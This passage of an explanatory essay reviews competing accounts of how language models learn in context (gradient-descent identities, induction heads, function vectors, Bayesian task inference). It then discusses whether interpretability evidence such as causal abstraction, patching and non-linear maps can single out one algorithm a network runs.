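
The identity also differs from fine-tuning, which produces one set of weights for all later queries. In the identity, each query has its own weight change, because both a and d depend on the query. Dherin and colleagues tried to find a single weight change for a given context by fitting it to as many as 100 queries. In a one-layer regression model, the fitted change came close to reproducing the context's effect on new queries.

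In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025), Innocenti and Achour extended the identity to every position in the prompt, every layer, and the layer normalisation that most language models use. Their general formula needs only the MLP's inputs with and without the context. The result now applies more widely but is no better at distinguishing between algorithms, because it covers any change in the MLP's input, whatever the cause. They checked it on small regression transformers and left language models to future work.

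### Copying a pattern and carrying a task

The main rivals to the gradient descent explanation started from components that researchers had found inside language models. Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and predict that same token next. If "Mr Dursley" has appeared in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr".

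*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) summarize the evidence in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* Induction heads emerged in training just as models became better at using their context, and removing the heads made small models worse at it. But a head that only copies from the context can't complete "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", because "slow" hasn't appeared there.

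Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found heads that seem to represent the task itself. They used over 40 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals or French translations, and proceeded as follows:

1. For each task, they ran the model on many prompts with correct examples and averaged each attention head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
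3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They selected the heads with the largest effect across tasks, which for GPT-J meant 10 of its 448, and added up their average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

They then added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

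| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never continued 'The word "x" means' with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector added, it did so 55% of the time. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, so the layers after it must use it to compute the answer, rather than the vector writing the answer directly into the output.

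These interventions show that a single vector can carry much of what the examples contribute. Because the vector is an average over prompts with different examples, the particular word pairs can't matter much, which fits the idea that the model is retrieving a known task. However, earlier layers could also have produced the heads' outputs by running some learning procedure, just as a regression model computes a weight vector from its examples. And a model could have learned all of these tasks from ordinary text, so the results don't show what happens when the examples define a new rule.

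Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head on both behaviours and compared the top 2% for each. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. But the scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head ranked above at least 90% of heads for induction. Removing the best induction heads could therefore also weaken the function-vector mechanism. To prevent this, they spared the top 2% of one kind when removing heads of the other. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average.

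They measured the effect on accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. They also measured the effect on how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, the measure Olsson and colleagues had used.

| Model size | Accuracy with ten examples | Prediction of the 500th token against the 50th |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | both kinds of head matter about equally | neither matters clearly more than random heads |
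| Over 1 billion parameters | function-vector heads matter much more; induction heads matter about as little as random ones | induction heads matter more, but their lead shrinks with size |

Much of the disagreement therefore came from using "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities. Induction heads help larger models use a long text, and function-vector heads help them follow examples. For models above a billion parameters, the evidence has settled the dispute over following examples against the copying account. Evidence from small models would have been misleading, because the two kinds of head look equally important in the smallest model studied.

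Induction heads and function-vector heads may be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

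### Inferring which task it is

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model treats the examples as evidence about which task the prompt comes from. In simplified form:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | query, task) · P(task | examples), added up over tasks

The example "France: Paris" fits both "give the capital" and "give the largest city". "Australia: Canberra" fits only "give the capital", so all the probability moves to that task, and the answer for Turkey is Ankara, not Istanbul.

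This account explains a result that is hard to explain by gradient descent. According to a review by Dherin and colleagues, Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving the examples random labels doesn't dramatically reduce accuracy. Gradient steps on random labels should hurt accuracy, but even a wrongly labelled film review shows that the task is to judge reviews. Dherin and colleagues also cite later work by Wei and colleagues, in which larger models did learn from switched labels. The effect must also depend on the task, since GPT-J lost most of its accuracy when Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers. A shuffled list of antonyms reveals much less about the task than a list of reviews marked "positive" and "negative".

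The Bayesian account doesn't necessarily compete with the others, because it may describe what the model computes rather than how. If the hidden weights and the noise in a regression problem are normally distributed, ridge regression gives the best Bayesian prediction. Akyürek and colleagues' regression models matched that prediction, so their behavior was consistent with Bayesian inference, but the match didn't show which algorithm they ran. In a language model, function-vector heads could carry the result of inferring the task.

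Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) use the Bayesian approach in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* to explain why models change strategy during training. They trained transformers on mixtures of tasks and described the models' predictions as a blend of two strategies. One assumes that the prompt's task appeared in the training data, and the other allows for any task of the same general kind. The balance between them depends on how well each fits the data and how complex each is, and a model can move from the second strategy to the first as training continues. The framework closely predicts the models' outputs without using the weights, so it is a strong account of behaviour but doesn't show what the layers do under either strategy.

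### Three versions of the claim

"Language models learn in context by gradient descent" can mean several things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

| Version | Status |
|---|---|
| Prompting a pretrained model is equivalent to fine-tuning it on the examples by ordinary gradient descent | Refuted |
| A pretrained model runs some form of gradient descent on its activations, for some tasks | Untested |
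| The effect of a prompt can be written as a weight change or a series of gradient steps | Too weak to test |

Two facts each refute the claim that a pretrained model learns from its prompt by standard gradient descent. The order of examples in a prompt affects the model's output, but order doesn't matter in standard gradient descent. Gradient descent also requires errors from later layers, which a layer can't use before those layers have produced them. Taking one step per example would make order matter, but it would still require those errors. The looser claim that prompting resembles fine-tuning is harder to refute, but most of the similarity scores offered as evidence for it have turned out to be uninformative.

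The second version is the natural extension of the regression results, and none of these studies tests it directly. Shen and colleagues came closest, but they had to guess which weights the implicit model might occupy. A better test would use the fact that an example's influence in gradient descent depends on the error, which Dai and colleagues' derivation left out. Suppose a model has read several examples of a made-up rule and already predicts the next example's label correctly. Under gradient descent, that next example should contribute almost nothing to the final answer. Researchers could overwrite the correct prediction with a wrong one, leave the label in place, and measure what the example contributes to the query. The contribution should grow with the error if the model is descending a gradient, and stay about the same if its heads only copy labels or pass on a known task.

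## Whether internal evidence can single out one algorithm in principle

Experiments could narrow down most of the questions still open in these disputes. It is harder to say whether any amount of such evidence could rule out all but one algorithm. Psychologists argued over a version of this question in the 1970s.

Their dispute was about mental images. One side held that people store an image as something like a picture, a spatial array of points. The other held that people store it as abstract propositions, closer to sentences, such as "this line meets that one at a right angle". The psychologist John Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour can't decide between the two views. A theory of representation predicts no behaviour until someone adds a theory of the processes that operate on the representation, and a change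 in the processes can offset a change in the representation.

Anderson's proof splits a model of the mind into three processes. E encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, T turns one representation into another, and D turns a representation into a response. Suppose these work on pictures, and f is a reversible translation from pictures into propositions. A rival model that uses only propositions can then have the processes

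E\* = f · E

T\* = f · T · f⁻¹

D\* = D · f⁻¹

Each line reads from right to left. T\*, for example, translates a proposition back into a picture, transforms the picture, and translates the result into a proposition. The rival gives the same response as the original model to every stimulus. It also goes through the same number of steps, so if each step takes as long as its counterpart, reaction times can't distinguish the models either.

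The formula for T\* specifies only what the step has to achieve, and the rival can often achieve it more directly, without using pictures as the formula seems to require. In one experiment, people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. A picture model could rotate a grid of filled squares by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright. A propositional model could list the letter's lines and corners, along with one number for its orientation, and change that number by the same small amount at each step.

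Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusion, because differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Anderson allowed that simplicity and efficiency might show whether people have one kind of code or two, but he thought only physiological data could show what the codes are like. He wrote that if someone opened a brain and saw a grid of data that matched the object, further doubt would be unreasonable. He thought such a discovery was possible in principle but unlikely.

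Researchers can record and change every activation in an artificial network, which gives them access that Anderson lacked. If internal evidence can single out an algorithm in any system, it should be able to do so in these networks.

### Causal abstraction

To use that access, researchers need a criterion for when a network runs an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule, in the simplest case with a fixed value. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map ω pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

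τ(network run under intervention i) = algorithm run under intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm.

A small example is exclusive-or, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. This network computes it:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

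y = h₁ − 2h₂

Two algorithms could describe the network. The gate algorithm computes p = (a OR b) and q = (a AND b), then answers "p and not q". It corresponds to the network if p is 1 whenever h₁ is positive and q equals h₂. In the one-step algorithm, the first neuron already solves the task. This algorithm computes r, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and answers "r and not q". It corresponds to the network if r is 1 only when h₁ is exactly 1. The table covers every combination of h₁ and h₂ that patching between inputs can produce.

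| Run | h₁ | h₂ | y | Gate algorithm | One-step algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs 1, 1 with h₁ from 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs 1, 1 with h₂ from 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Inputs 0, 0 with h₂ from 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms differ only in the fifth row, where y is 2. If any positive y counts as a 1, the gate algorithm passes and the one-step algorithm fails. If only a y of exactly 1 counts, the reverse happens. Ordinary inputs never produce a y of 2, so they don't show whether it should count as a 1. Even in a network with two hidden neurons, which algorithm passes depends partly on the map.

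A third algorithm doesn't match the network under any map. It checks separately for "a but not b" and "b but not a", then outputs 1 if either is true. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden activations, so the hidden layer contains no information about which of the two checks is true.

A variable in an algorithm rarely has its own neurons in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow researchers to describe a layer's activations differently, for example by rotating the axes, before matching parts of the layer to the algorithm. In one of their examples, a network judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for the two within-pair comparisons, but they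 found both comparisons after a rotation.

### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it in two ways.

In the first, they ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that made no errors. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that fit its activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

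In the second, they started with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searched for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They patched those neurons and measured how often the network's output matched the algorithm's after the same intervention, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 ways of assigning intermediate values to neurons that scored perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

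These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in the network as two explanations, and the 159 placements involve only two algorithms. The 45,543 explanations also had to pass a weaker test. A circuit that gives the right answers when run on its own may not be what produces them in the full network, and the gate labels only had to fit the activations, not predict the effects of interventions. Two different algorithms did both get perfect scores on interventions in the same network, which is more troubling.

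As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the problem. Exclusive-or also has only four possible inputs, so there are few different values to patch in, and many algorithms can give the same results for all of them. A language model's tasks are much richer, which might rule out more explanations. But nobody has shown this, and Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s.

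### Interventions that succeed by another route

An intervention can also have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a direction in a model's activations can seem to change a feature when it has instead changed the output by activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that normally has no effect on the output.

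An example with three activations shows how this could happen. The first carries the answer, which is +1 or −1. The second is a copy of the first that no later layer uses. The third is always 0 in normal operation. Later layers compute the output as the first activation plus twice the third.

| | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Run that supplies the patch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
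| Original run after patching | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher patches the direction that weights the second and third activations equally. Their sum has to rise from −1 to 1, so each goes up by 1. The output flips exactly as it would if the direction carried the answer. But the real answer, in the first activation, hasn't changed, and the third activation is at a value it never normally takes. Patching the second or third activation alone would have no effect, which would reveal the problem.

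Makelov and colleagues conclude that further evidence is needed to show that the patched direction is the one the model uses, not that this kind of patching is useless. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply is that an explanation found this way is still useful because it lets people predict and control the model.

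That answer is useful to someone who wants to steer a model, but it does little to resolve a dispute about which algorithm the model runs on ordinary inputs, because a pathway that is inactive on those inputs can't be part of that algorithm.

### When the map can be anything

In the exclusive-or example, two simple maps led to different conclusions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. The researcher applies the map to a layer's activations, replaces part of the result with values from another input, reverses the map and runs the rest of the network.

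They proved that some map of this kind gives a perfect match between a network and any algorithm for the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
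- The network gives the right answers.

The second and third conditions suggest how such a map works. Since the activations identify the input, the map can look up the value of any variable the algorithm would compute from it. Since each output has some activations that lead to it, the map can send a patched state to activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm therefore comes from the map, which uses the network only as a record of the input and a way to produce outputs. Anderson's translation f made one kind of representation behave like another in much the same way, so looking inside the system doesn't help if the translation can be arbitrary.

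This result doesn't apply to the small exclusive-or network, which breaks the second condition by giving the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activations. Language models can't be expected to break that condition, because Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly gives every input different activations, ignoring rounding.

They then trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. Their algorithm first works out whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the answer. With a powerful enough map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model can't, so the map must have learned how to do it.

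The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A complex non-linear map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

In a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, non-linear maps also erased a difference between layers. The algorithm that compares the objects within each pair fitted the first layers much better than the third when the maps were linear, but it fitted every layer almost perfectly when they were non-linear. Another algorithm, which only stores the first object, scored about 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small. Even when a theorem proves that a suitable map exists, training may not produce it.

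### What justifies a limit

If only linear maps count, the theorem no longer applies, and many algorithms fail the test. But this restriction needs a justification other than that it gives the desired result.

One reason, which also favors linear probes, is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so the network can readily use a quantity that is encoded linearly. If it takes a ten-layer probe to extract a quantity, that quantity is present only in the sense that the input it can be computed from is present.

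Generalisation is another reason. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names, and it failed on sentences with different names. It had fitted the particular names rather than a general step in the model's computation. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

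Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any map, since even a bizarre map gives full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. People who ask for a model's algorithm usually want to know what the model will do on untried inputs or after more training, and a map that works like a lookup table can't be used to predict that. Sutter and colleagues also think generalisation should be central, but they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

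Allowing only linear maps between a model and an algorithm can still be wrong in a particular case. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position, but they knew of no similar case in a pretrained language model. Othello-GPT appeared to encode black and white non-linearly, but it turned out to encode "mine" and "yours" linearly. Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw linear maps match the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so the maps can also do some of the computation themselves.

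For these reasons, testing each map is safer than trusting every map of a given type. A researcher could fit the map on some inputs, freeze it, and measure the match on clearly different inputs, then repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the match is good only in the trained network and carries over to new inputs, the network is probably responsible for the match.

### Whether there is one true algorithm

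Researchers also disagree about what an explanation of a network is meant to be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes much of the field as a form of scientific realism, in which researchers look for the one true algorithm behind a behaviour.

Realists have several good arguments. The weights determine what a network will do under every possible intervention, so the object of study is well defined. If two explanations pass all the tests so far, a stricter test may separate them, as the fifth row did in the exclusive-or example. More than one explanation may also be correct. If a network contains two mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, it runs both, and the true account includes both. Compact proofs also show that a guarantee derived from the weights can sometimes support an explanation.

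These definite facts belong to the whole network, but people want a much shorter description, and more than one may fit. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make identical predictions. A coarse description can also be true alongside a finer one, and the unifying account of the clock and pizza algorithms is best understood as a coarse description of this kind.

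The statistical view starts from the concern that a method can easily find something that isn't there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result, in which a probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

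On this view, an explanation is an estimate, so its proponents should state which questions about the network it is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured errors. They should also report its uncertainty and compare it with a null hypothesis, such as the same network with random weights or with weights saved partway through training. Deutch and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they ran their similarity measures on untrained networks, and it undid much of the evidence that prompting resembles fine-tuning.

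*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a comparison with random weights a low bar. The comparison can eliminate explanations that would fit anything, but two incompatible explanations may both pass. The paper distinguishes two causes of this problem. If the researcher allowed too many kinds of explanation, the remedy is to allow fewer. If the network has several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce the behavior, the remedy is more targeted interventions.

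Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that evidence identifies a class of explanations rather than a single one, and that the class depends on which tests researchers can run. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Researchers who make a claim about a model should therefore state which alternative explanations their experiments could not rule out.

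Pragmatists choose among the remaining explanations by simplicity or usefulness. Anderson leaned toward this view. He thought it more worthwhile to build one model that accounts for the data than to prove that no other could. He also pointed out that a model with equivalents can still make false predictions, in which case its equivalents are wrong too.

Simplicity can be a practical reason to prefer one algorithm over another. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that matches a simple algorithm except on one input, where the network gives the wrong answer. A second algorithm, with an exception built in for that input, matches the network perfectly. Most people would still prefer the first and call the exception a mistake, because the simple algorithm is likely to be a better guide to other inputs. But simplicity can't decide every case. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should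 reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

An intervention that works through a dormant pathway may be enough for steering a model, but not for judging whether the model will stay reliable on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who judge methods by practical benchmarks can't tell from success alone when a method will keep working, which depends on causes inside the model.

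### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Some questions need less than a full explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask only whether two models share an algorithm. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two models, they do the following:

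1. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour, so that a variant should still run the same algorithm as the original.
2. They measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. They check whether a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.
4. They repeat this many times and convert the result into a score called congruity.

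Congruity is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant. It is 1 if each is closer to its own variant only half the time, in which case the activations provide no evidence of two different algorithms.

The method was tested on transformers written by hand, so their algorithms were known. Each model decided whether a list of ten numbers was a permutation of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Across 100 variants of each algorithm, models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflects how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are the same.

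Average congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name-completion task was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found that the families use different circuits for this task. If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

The method still requires some knowledge of the models, because making variants means knowing which parts can safely change. For the language models, that knowledge came from circuits identified in earlier studies, so an error in those circuits could carry over. The method also measures similarity with linear maps, which again assumes something about how networks encode information. And a high score doesn't identify the algorithm that two models share. But researchers could apply the method to networks trained on modular addition with constant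 and with learned attention, without first deciding whether to call either one a clock or a pizza.
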